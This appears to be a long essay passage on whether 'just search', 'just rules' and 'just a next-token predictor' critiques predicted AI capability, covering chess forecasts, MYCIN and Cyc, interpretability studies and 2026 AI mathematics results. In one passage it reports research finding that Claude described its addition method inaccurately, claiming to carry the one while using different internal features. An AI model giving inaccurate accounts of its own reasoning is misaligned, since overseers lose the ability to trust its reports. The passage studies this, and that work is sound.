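Another contributor, Paul Hsieh, made an almost perfect "just X" argument when he complained that Deep Thought "is just a machine" and that its play showed this. He guessed, almost correctly, that a program would beat the champion in about 1996, but he was willing to bet that it would not be Deep Thought or Deep Blue. A third contributor, Richard Title, ignored style and calculated the effect of faster hardware. He wrote that a program rated 2400 would search less than one ply deeper on a chip four times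 as fast, so it would reach 2600 at best. He thought a machine with a thousand processors would be more interesting.

The same discussion reports a survey at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, in which 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted when a program would be able to defeat the human champion. The median answer was apparently about 2000. The mean was 2005, but it excludes those who answered "never", so it understates the group's scepticism.

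Some specialists outside the survey were more confident. Keene's *Computer slayer* (1989) reports that Hans Berliner, a leading figure in American computer chess, expected machines to overtake the champion within four years, and Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) attributes a similar forecast to Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in June 1989 that known techniques and better hardware would plausibly be enough to do so within ten years, and he was right.

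| Forecast made | Forecaster | Predicted date | Compared with 1997 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | Simon | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| 1982 | The Spracklens | 1997 | Correct |
| 1982 | Thompson | After 2002 | More than 5 years late |
| 1986 | Levy, extending a curve of past ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | Berliner | By 1993 | 4 years early |
| 1989 | Median of 43 specialists | About 2000 | 3 years late |
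| 1989 | Levy, in the same survey | 2014 | 17 years late |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| 1993 | Hyatt | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

Levy's two entries make the most useful comparison because they come from the same man. In 1986 he extended a curve of program ratings from 1967 to 1985 and got 1994. In 1989 he gave his own opinion, which was 2014. He presumably knew at least as much about chess programs by then, but his opinion was much further from the truth than his curve. At the end of 1989 he played Deep Thought and lost all four games.

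One man's forecasts can't establish that extrapolating trends predicts better than judgement. Several people who knew how the programs worked expected too much of them, so the table doesn't show that such people consistently underrated the programs. The specialists in Edmonton typically predicted a date only about three years too late, a small error for a forecast made eight years ahead. The forecasts that underrated the programs most came from people who reasoned from what search could not do, without asking how much stronger each increase in speed was making it.

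The scores also depend on what counts as beating the champion. After the match, Levy (1997) concluded that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, which is a weaker claim than saying it was better than Kasparov. Programs drew matches with Kasparov and his successor Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and 2003, and Kramnik lost clearly to Deep Fritz in 2006. If beating the champion means being demonstrably superior, the survey's mean of 2005 was very accurate and Hsu's team was at least a decade too early. Hyatt's forecast was too late under either definition.

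### "They simply calculate"

Deep Blue's play in the second game shocked even its own developers, who knew exactly how it worked, Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World*. After it won the match, some people used its mechanism as a reason to think less of the victory. A writer in the Washington Examiner said of computers playing chess, "They do not think. They simply calculate," and reported that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes available for an average move. That speed is why the machine was so strong, yet the writer cited it to show what the machine lacked. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that the true test of a computer's intelligence was creativity, such as the ability to write fiction, according to *Blues for Deep Blue* in The Wilson Quarterly. This is the AI effect again, but the people who responded this way weren't underrating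 Deep Blue's chess, since the match was already over.

*How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) is the best-known reply. Drew McDermott, who taught AI at Yale, admitted that a year earlier he had told his students that computers were many years from challenging the best players. He agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, but his reason was that it was so narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

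McDermott rejected the argument that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly". He argued that any successful explanation of intelligence must break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, and the operations of single neurons presumably fit that description. Suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the position with 10,000 others that he has studied. The grandmaster is unaware of doing this, so the right comparison "just occurs" to him and we call it insight. If a computer did the same thing, we would watch it plod through the 10,000 positions and call it blind. McDermott compared people who denied that Deep Blue thinks about chess to someone who insists that "an airplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings".

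His example shows that people can judge the same process differently depending on whether they can see its steps. It doesn't show that Deep Blue thinks, because we can observe flying from outside, but people disagree about whether we can observe thinking that way.

Some AI researchers were disappointed for another reason. McCarthy had correctly forecast the victory but thought it taught researchers little about intelligence. In his review *AI as Sport* (1997), he called it the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and a major sporting event. He had wanted chess to do for AI what the fruit fly had done for genetics, and he compared the result to breeding fruit flies for racing, which would produce some science but mainly very fast flies.

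The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton thinks this distaste for brute force has misled his field. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he writes that most computer chess researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game and were dismayed when massive search won. He calls them "not good losers" and says they objected that brute force was neither a general strategy nor how people play. In Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he argues, researchers also built in their own knowledge, which was satisfying and helped at first, but general methods that used growing computing power eventually did better.

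The chess record partly supports Sutton. Even after Deep Thought had beaten grandmasters, researchers in *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), prepared for a leading AI conference, were still asking "Is search sufficient?" But Sutton was arguing a case in a short essay, and he simplified the winning machines. "Just search" was already an incomplete description of how they worked in 1997. Deep Thought's designers had tuned about 120 features of its scoring, such as piece placement and pawn structure, to match the moves in 900 games by masters. A grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, worked full-time with the Deep Blue team to find weaknesses in its play.

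### Go, and chess without search

Search alone was not enough for every game. Thompson (1990) wrote that chess was "steadily yielding to the onslaught of technology" and hoped that the board game Go would teach AI researchers what chess had not. A Go player has around 250 legal moves per turn, and nobody had found a simple way to score an unfinished position. Bengio and Conitzer point out in *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?* that programs reached human level in Go only when researchers added neural networks that gave them something like an intuition for good moves. Someone who said in 1990 that "just search" could never beat the best players would have been wrong about chess but, with the methods then available, right about Go. Since "just search" described the programs for both games, only the details of the games could have shown the difference.

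In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and beat the leading program, Stockfish, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. It still searched, but it used a neural network to choose which moves to consider and to evaluate the resulting positions. Stockfish added its own neural network in 2020.

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to play chess without search, using ten million games whose positions Stockfish had evaluated. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest, without examining any replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess. "Just search" would be the wrong description of how it plays, although search contributed to its training because Stockfish uses it to evaluate positions.

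## Were critics right that expert systems were "just rules"?

Most people who argued that relying on search would limit chess programs turned out to be wrong. Similar scepticism about expert systems, the rule-based programs that many companies adopted in the 1980s, was much more accurate. By the early 1990s most of the first commercial systems had fallen out of use, and the general-purpose reasoning machines that enthusiasts had promised did not exist. Yet "it just follows rules" was a poor guide to how well such a program would do the specific job it was built for.

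### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Researchers at Stanford University began work in 1972 on MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis. Its medical knowledge consisted of about 500 if-then rules. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) presents MYCIN as one of several programs that provide data on how far people can program intelligent behaviour.

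MYCIN used *backward chaining*, working back from a possible conclusion to the evidence for it. The program started with a hypothesis, such as tuberculosis, and searched for rules that could establish it. It then tried to establish each rule's conditions in the same way, and prompted the doctor for information when it had no rule for a condition.

Few medical rules hold without exception, so the builders gave each one a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Here are two simplified rules of this kind:

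1. If the patient has had headaches for more than a week, the meningitis is chronic (0.8).
2. If the meningitis is chronic and the patient has been in contact with tuberculosis, the cause is tuberculosis (0.5).

To test for tuberculosis, the program finds rule 2, whose first condition leads it to rule 1. Suppose the doctor is certain about both the headaches and the contact. Rule 1 then gives "chronic" a certainty of 0.8. A set of conditions is only as certain as the weakest of them, so rule 2 gives tuberculosis a certainty of

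0.5 × min(0.8, 1) = 0.4

If a separate rule also supports tuberculosis, with a certainty of 0.3, the program adds 30% of the remaining distance to 1:

0.4 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.58

MYCIN could also show the doctor which rules it had used. Anyone who followed its reasoning would see matching and multiplication, but nothing that looked like medical insight.

### Could rules match specialists?

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases, and the researchers prepared a detailed summary of each. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended drugs from the summaries. To these recommendations the researchers added the treatment the patients had actually received.

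Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all ten recommendations for each case. The judges did not know who had made the recommendations, or that one came from a computer. They rated each one as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as "acceptable".

| Source of the recommendation | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted it (out of 10) | Cases in which it missed a treatable infection |
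| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but by only two ratings out of 80 over the best specialist. Ten cases are too few to show that it was better, but they do show that it could perform about as well as the specialists. The judges often disagreed with one another, so its score of 65% does not mean that a third of its advice was bad. In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, four of the eight judges had prescribed exactly the same treatment.

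So anyone who inferred from "just rules" that the program could not match specialists at this task was wrong. Yu and colleagues thought it did well partly because its procedure was systematic. Doctors say that one has to think of a disease to recognise it, and the program checks its rules for rare diseases every time. Five of the seven missed infections in the table occurred in a single case of tuberculous meningitis, in which a week of headaches and other symptoms was a subtle clue.

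However, the task covered only one part of a doctor's work, because people had already examined each patient and written down the relevant facts. The comparison was still fair, since the human prescribers worked from the same summaries.

Rules also proved useful in business. Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers in so many configurations that technical editors had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts. The checking held up production, and several attempts to automate it had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who wrote about Deep Blue) built a rule-based program, later called XCON, and Digital received the first version, with about 750 rules, in 1980. It worked in the opposite direction from MYCIN, starting with the order and adding components when a rule's conditions were met.

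Digital was still using XCON at the end of the decade, when *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a paper by members of its own team, reviewed ten years of work. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. By then the program had more than 10,000 rules, and Digital needed a permanent staff to update them as its products changed.

### What the rules left out

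Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the field. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1983) accepted that MYCIN performed about as well as experts when people used it as intended. But he called expert systems "brittle", meaning they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not detect their own limits.

His main example was cholera. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss long before the course ended. MYCIN had rules linking bacteria to drugs but no representation of death or of how an illness develops over time. It could not answer the question "What bad things might happen if I give this patient penicillin?"

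McCarthy thought the problem was that a rule stores a fact only as part of one procedure. People who know that colliding objects make a noise can use this to make a noise, avoid making one or explain one they have heard. A program with a rule for explaining noises could not use that rule to avoid making one. William Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* similarly argues that MYCIN's rules left out much of the structure, strategy and supporting knowledge behind them. For example, one rule advised against giving tetracycline to young children but did not mention that the drug can stain their developing teeth. A doctor who knows this can also tell when saving a child's life matters more than avoiding stains.

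An expert system could give absurd answers outside its subject. *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (Stanford Magazine, 2023) reports that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, liked to describe a 1980s program that diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles. A program with rules about spots, but none about what kinds of things can fall ill, has no way to rule out a car.

Builders could fix any of these mistakes by adding rules, but a person had to find and write each rule. This was the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to promote expert systems, recognized it early. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) listed acquiring experts' knowledge among the field's important technical problems. Specialists often could not say how they reached a decision, and when a builder proposed a rule, they usually replied that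 it seemed true until you had seen enough patients.

MYCIN could not avoid the bottleneck by learning from its cases. McCarthy thought it would be difficult to modify it to learn from experience, because it never compared one patient with another. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and MYCIN rejected the name of the new bacterium as an "unrecognized response" until somebody updated it. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use. Experts McCarthy consulted disagreed about whether it would have been safe if kept up to date, or was unusable because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits.

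### The Dreyfuses' argument

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had lost to Mac Hack, turned to expert systems with his brother Stuart, who taught operations research at Berkeley. Their book *Mind over Machine* (1986) argued that human experts do not follow rules at all. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, summarise its account of how adults acquire a skill, using driving as one example:

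| Stage | What the driver does |
| --- | --- |
| Novice | Follows rules about simple features, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour |
| Advanced beginner | Also notices things that are hard to define, such as an engine that sounds strained |
| Competent | Chooses a plan, which determines what to pay attention to |
| Proficient | Sees at once that the car is going too fast for a bend, then works out what to do |
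| Expert | Slows down without having to decide |

If this is right, experts who are asked for their rules by a builder go back to being beginners and recite rules they learned in school but no longer use. A computer can outdo a human beginner by applying those rules faster and more accurately, but the Dreyfuses concluded that it would be "at best competent". In *Mindless Machines* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1984), they predicted that "no program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts."

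They supported the account of expertise with an experiment by Stuart Dreyfus. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, added numbers read aloud at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He still more than held his own. This suggests that a strong player can find good moves without much conscious calculation, but it can't show that his brain follows no rules. Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck had already offered another explanation in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They compared expertise to tying one's shoes, which once took thought but is now automatic because the mind has "compiled" the steps.

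The prediction depends partly on who was right about the brain, but it also assumes that a program must work as experts do to perform as well as they do. The MYCIN evaluation had cast doubt on that assumption five years earlier. MYCIN did not clearly surpass the specialists, so the evaluation did not strictly refute the prediction. But the result is hard to reconcile with the Dreyfuses' broader statement that such programs "cannot rival" the experts whose rules they use.

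The critics' best medical evidence concerned Internist-I, which diagnosed illnesses across internal medicine, a much wider subject than MYCIN's. Researchers compared it with doctors on 19 patients who had 43 confirmed conditions between them. The program missed 18 of these conditions, hospital clinicians missed 15 and a committee of experts missed 8. Together with MYCIN's result, this suggests that a program's performance depended on the breadth of its subject as well as its use of rules, although two studies with different designs can't establish that.

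The Dreyfuses also cited David Levy's easy win over the chess program Cray Blitz in 1984. This was weak evidence for their claim, because much of Cray Blitz's strength came from search rather than from rules taken from masters, and within five years Levy had lost every game of a match against Deep Thought.

### How the builders replied

Randall Davis of MIT, who had worked on MYCIN, was due to debate Stuart Dreyfus at a major AI conference in August 1985, on a panel recorded as *Expert Systems: How Far Can They Go?* (Winograd, Davis and colleagues, 1985). They disagreed about DENDRAL, among other things, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer output. Dreyfus and his brother had dismissed a report that it outperformed expert chemists in some areas, because most chemists do not specialise in reading such output. In *dendral performance* (Davis, 1985), an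 email to two colleagues, Davis called the brothers' claims "unreasonable" and asked for particular families of molecules on which DENDRAL equalled a specialist reader. This was a sensible way to settle the dispute, because it replaced a general argument about rules with a comparison on a specific task.

Other builders conceded more. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, described the Dreyfus brothers' history of AI as "approximately correct as far as it goes". He objected that they had left out his programme for giving computers common sense, which he had thought difficult when he proposed it in 1958.

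In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) compared the field's inflated expectations with the results of real projects. They recommended programming a system directly, the simplest approach, mainly when it needed little knowledge and that knowledge seldom changed. *The Fifth Generation* had been far more ambitious. In it, Feigenbaum and McCorduck predicted machines that would learn, make decisions and organise knowledge for any purpose from medical diagnosis to education. The New York Review of Books noted at the time that the book's jacket even promised machines that could understand speech and writing.

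Lenat gave the most ambitious reply. He agreed that expert systems failed for lack of common sense, but he thought people could write it down. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter by hand the everyday facts that are too obvious to put in an encyclopedia. Once it had enough of them, the system was supposed to start learning for itself in the mid-1990s by reading ordinary text. Lenat (1995) recalled that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd knew they had "little chance of success" but saw no alternative.

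Cyc did acquire some of the common sense it was meant to have. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that looked for insider dealing at a bank. It flagged two people because an old organisational chart showed that they had once sat next to each other, from which it inferred that they knew each other. But Cyc's staff still interviewed experts and went through documents to prepare it for each new job. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that Cyc's 30 million or so assertions took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and concludes that the promised breakthrough to independent learning never came.

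Cyc was a long, well-funded attempt to overcome the limitation that McCarthy and the Dreyfuses had identified, and it ran into the same bottleneck. One failed project doesn't prove that nobody could have succeeded with rules.

### What had happened by the early 1990s

Expert systems had become common in business without becoming general. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes. Companies are more likely to publish their successes, so these records are weak evidence of how often expert systems succeeded. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of organisations in the United Kingdom, found that they were used very little, and often in routine roles.

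T. Grandon Gill avoided part of this bias by taking a catalogue of commercial systems compiled in 1987 and phoning to find out what had become of them. Over the next five years, most fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. Forecasters had expected the market to reach $4 billion, but it reached about a tenth of that.

| Forecast | What had happened |
| --- | --- |
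| Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983: machines that learn and reason for almost any purpose | Many useful systems for narrow tasks, but no such general machine |
| McCarthy, 1983: expert systems are hard to extend beyond their original scope | Correct |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1984: programs using experts' rules will never surpass those experts | Largely held, although MYCIN had matched specialists on one task |
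| Lenat, 1984: enough hand-entered knowledge will let Cyc learn by reading from the mid-1990s | Cyc was still relying on hand-entered knowledge, and the breakthrough did not follow |

Gill's figures do not clearly support the Dreyfuses, because he found that many systems were short-lived for reasons other than poor technical or economic performance. The most important causes seemed to be managerial, such as users who did not accept a system, developers who left, changes in company priorities and trouble moving from development to maintenance.

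Some of these managerial problems probably had a technical cause. A program that cannot learn depends on people who understand its rules well enough to change them, so it starts to go out of date when they leave. Digital could afford to maintain XCON because it saved so much money, but a smaller company that lost the developer of a useful program could not do the same. The critics who identified this weakness were those who pointed to the effort of getting knowledge into the rules, not those who said that rules could not produce expert advice.

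### Which criticisms were useful?

"MYCIN just follows rules" was true both when it matched the specialists on meningitis and when it gave dangerous advice on cholera, so nobody could have used that criticism to predict which would happen. McCarthy named a missing ability, reasoning about how a situation changes over time, and tied it to the way MYCIN stored its knowledge. From that, one could predict that MYCIN's advice would be sound where the right drug was all that mattered, and unsafe where the patient might die before the drug worked. Pfungst's account of Clever Hans likewise made it possible to predict where the horse would fail.

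Part of the Dreyfuses' own argument passes the same test. Their point about extracting rules was useful because it identified a bottleneck. From it, they expected that experts would keep producing exceptions and that adding rules would not yield common sense. But in *Mindless Machines* they also argued that no machine could ever imitate the human qualities behind most expertise, which doesn't follow from any limitation of rules.

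The critics soon had to consider machines that worked differently. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) welcomed neural networks as closer to their account of skill, because a network learns from examples without anyone having to supply a theory of the subject. But they doubted that networks would generalise sensibly. They retold a legend about an army network that seemed to recognise tanks hidden among trees but had really learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. They argued that to generalise as people do, a network would have to share the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections and even socialisation.

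The tank story describes a real way for a network to fail, but the requirement the Dreyfuses drew from it was too strong for at least one of their favourite examples, chess. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play chess at grandmaster level without search, and it had no human upbringing. Its play is much closer to the Dreyfuses' description of an expert than to that of a program following an expert's rules.

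## What has "just a next-token predictor" predicted about language models?

MYCIN's builders wrote its rules, so they could trace how it reached any conclusion. A language model instead learns its procedures in training. Someone who knows "how a language model works" may therefore know its training objective, its architecture or the procedures it learned, and these support very different predictions.

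### Objective, architecture and learned computation

The *training objective* is the quantity that training tries to improve. A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of N tokens, next-token prediction means reducing the average *cross-entropy*:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the example "To be or not to", after which a model should expect "be". If the model gives "be" a probability of 0.9, that token adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the sum. If it gives "be" only 0.01, the token adds about 4.61. The average over the tokens, L, is the *pretraining loss*. Raising e to the power L gives the *perplexity*, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing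 among ten equally likely tokens.

The *architecture* is the way the network's parts connect. Most language models are *transformers*, which use a mechanism called attention to update the numbers that represent each token based on its context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network link "it" to "class".

The *learned computation* is the procedure the trained network carries out. Developers choose the objective and architecture before training, so a person can know both completely and still know almost nothing about what the network has learned. Millière and Buckner accept that facts about an untrained model can answer some questions, since there are provable limits on what a transformer can compute. But they argue that for most abilities, researchers have to study the trained model. Most "just X" claims about language models are based only on the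 objective.

### What it takes to predict hard text

A model can predict "be" with little more than having seen the line before, but other text is harder. Suppose a document contains "348 × 275 =" followed by 95,700. If a model has learned only that the answer has five digits, it must spread its probability evenly over 90,000 numbers. Its loss is then ln 90,000, or about 11.4, if we treat the answer as one token. A model that can multiply has almost no loss. A model could also memorise the products of three-digit numbers, but there are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, far more than anyone has written out, so it has to calculate those products to predict them well.

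The same reasoning applies to a list of chess moves. The moves came from players looking at a board, so a model that tracks the board will predict them better than one that has learned only which moves often follow each other. More generally, predicting hard text well can require modelling whatever produced it.

The phrase "next-token predictor" describes what training rewards, but not what the model learns. If multiplication problems make up one in a million training tokens, learning to solve them lowers the average loss by only about 0.00001, and the network may get most of that reduction from a shortcut. A model trained this way could learn to multiply properly or only to make clever guesses.

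Post-training changes the objective itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer y to a request x, the developers' system gives that answer a reward R, and training adjusts the network to raise the average reward:

J = E[R(x, y)]

Suppose 70% of the web pages discussing a puzzle give the same wrong answer. A model gets the lowest cross-entropy on those pages by giving that answer a probability of 0.7. A model trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one scores highest by always giving the right one. It can score higher by first writing out a chain of thought, if that leads to better answers. This second model still produces one token at a time, but "predictor" is a misleading word for it, because it is not being trained to match the next token of an existing text.

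### What researchers have found inside the networks

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether models only look up memorised patterns or also use internal representations of the things they deal with. He counts an internal state as a representation of some feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it helps the system behave reliably when circumstances change slightly, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A street map meets these conditions when somebody navigates by it, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk.

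One clear test used the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million randomly generated games. It was given only the names of squares, without the board or the rules. After training, about 0.01% of the moves it proposed were illegal. To check for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The network still made almost no illegal moves in those games.

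They next trained a second, smaller network to work out the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. It was wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, compared with roughly a quarter when it was given activity from an untrained network. They then altered Othello-GPT's internal activity as if a disc had changed colour. Its proposed moves changed to suit the new board, even when no legal game could have led to that position. By Yetman's conditions, this is strong evidence that the network used a representation of the board. The description "just predicts the next move" was accurate, but it gave no reason to look for such a representation.

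Othello is unusually easy to represent because the list of moves determines the whole position, whereas text about medicine or politics leaves out most of what it describes. A later analysis, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), suggests that the network computes the board position using many small rules, each covering a few squares, rather than one general procedure.

Researchers at Anthropic found something similar to planning in a commercial model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended with "grab it", and the model wrote a second line that ended with "rabbit". They found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different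 line that ended with "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line leading up to "green".

Planning ahead can help a model predict the next word. Poets choose many of their rhymes in advance, so a model that guesses the rhyme early can better predict the words that lead to it. The training objective therefore doesn't support the common inference that a system producing one word at a time cannot plan ahead.

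Other findings are closer to what sceptics expected. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how several models did short sums. They found that the models used a collection of heuristics rather than a general method of addition or a memorised list of answers. Individual neurons recognised simple numerical patterns and made the matching answers more likely. For instance, one neuron might favour answers between 150 and 180, and another answers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns, and a few more neurons can settle which is right.

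The Anthropic researchers similarly found that Claude used two sets of features to add 36 and 59. One estimated the rough size of the answer, while the other computed the final digit, 5, from 6 and 9. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude instead described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. A model's own explanation is therefore not a reliable description of its mechanism.

Knowing these heuristics helps us predict a model's mistakes better than knowing its training objective does. If a model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, its wrong answers should often still have the correct last digit. The model may still do well at mathematics overall, because it need not rely on these heuristics for long sums if it writes out its steps or runs a calculator program.

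Nobody can yet claim to know fully how a large language model works, because even specialists have seen only parts of the computation it learns. Jack Lindsey's team reported in 2025 that its method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work likely to produce results within 18 months.

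### What the critics said models could not do

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made the best-known version of the "just X" argument about language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training data, using information about how the pieces combine but "without any reference to meaning". They called such a system a *stochastic* (involving chance) *parrot*.

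Some of their claims are about meaning. They wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models succeed at language tests, partly because the training data contains only the form of language. They expected large models to keep beating these tests and described this as cheating, so high scores can't refute their claim about understanding.

Bender and colleagues also wrote that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and that it couldn't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They inferred what a model learns to compute from what its training data contains. Othello-GPT shows that this inference is unsafe, since learning to predict sequences of symbols led it to model the board behind them. It does not show how much of the world GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had modelled.

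The 2021 paper's main claim about performance is that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", but it is hard to know which tasks those are. Bender and Koller had been more specific a year earlier. They said that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals", and GPT-3 soon gave the right answer. The 2021 paper has no comparable list of tasks that language models would remain unable to do.

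Bender and colleagues reasoned much better about risks. They argued that models would repeat and amplify prejudices in their training text, and they cited research in which larger models were easier to trick into revealing personal information from that text. These warnings do follow from the training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to text in its training set. The model will therefore sometimes reproduce that text, including parts its developers don't want repeated.

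Emily Bender went further in a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital in November 2023, saying that language models only mimic the use of language and that there were "almost no appropriate use cases for this technology" (Bender 2023). Whether a use is appropriate depends on bias and accountability as well as accuracy, so better models would not automatically prove her wrong. But her claim about usefulness is sweeping, and if it is right, good uses should be hard to find.

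A milder sceptical view compares language models to libraries. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, trace it to the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the writer Ted Chiang. Gopnik calls models a "cultural technology" like the printing press. Chiang compares prompting a model to searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling from what follows them. In Lederman and Mahowald's version, such technologies pass on existing information and are not themselves responsible for new ideas.

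Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model's sentences can be new and still get all their meaning from sentences that people wrote. They give the example of a program that swaps one name for another at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". They also raise a harder problem for the view that models' text always gets its meaning this way, which is that models can invent names for newly created things. For judging capability, it matters more whether a model can produce a new idea that is also correct.

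Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models are unreliable, has tied his doubts to specific dates. In June 2022, Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) published a list of tasks for a bet about AI in 2029. The tasks included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) announced another bet with that deadline. Its list includes the proof task and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries "with little or no human involvement".

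### The mathematics of 2026

Research mathematics is a hard test for the idea that models only recombine what they have read, because the training text contains no correct solution to an open problem. Pfungst tested the horse Clever Hans on the same principle and found that Hans could answer only when somebody present already knew the answer.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that as points are added to a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that it can grow faster than he thought. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list what followed, including an OpenAI proof in September that settled the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics.

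In October OpenAI released more than 370 further results. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her. She found the AI's paper almost impossible to read without another AI's help, and called one of its constructions "alien craziness".

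On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x has a 1/ln x chance of being prime. There would then be about 78,628 primes below a million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the gap never grows much beyond the square root of the number we count up to, which for a million is 1,000.

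The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement, and several independently written programs checked the reasoning.

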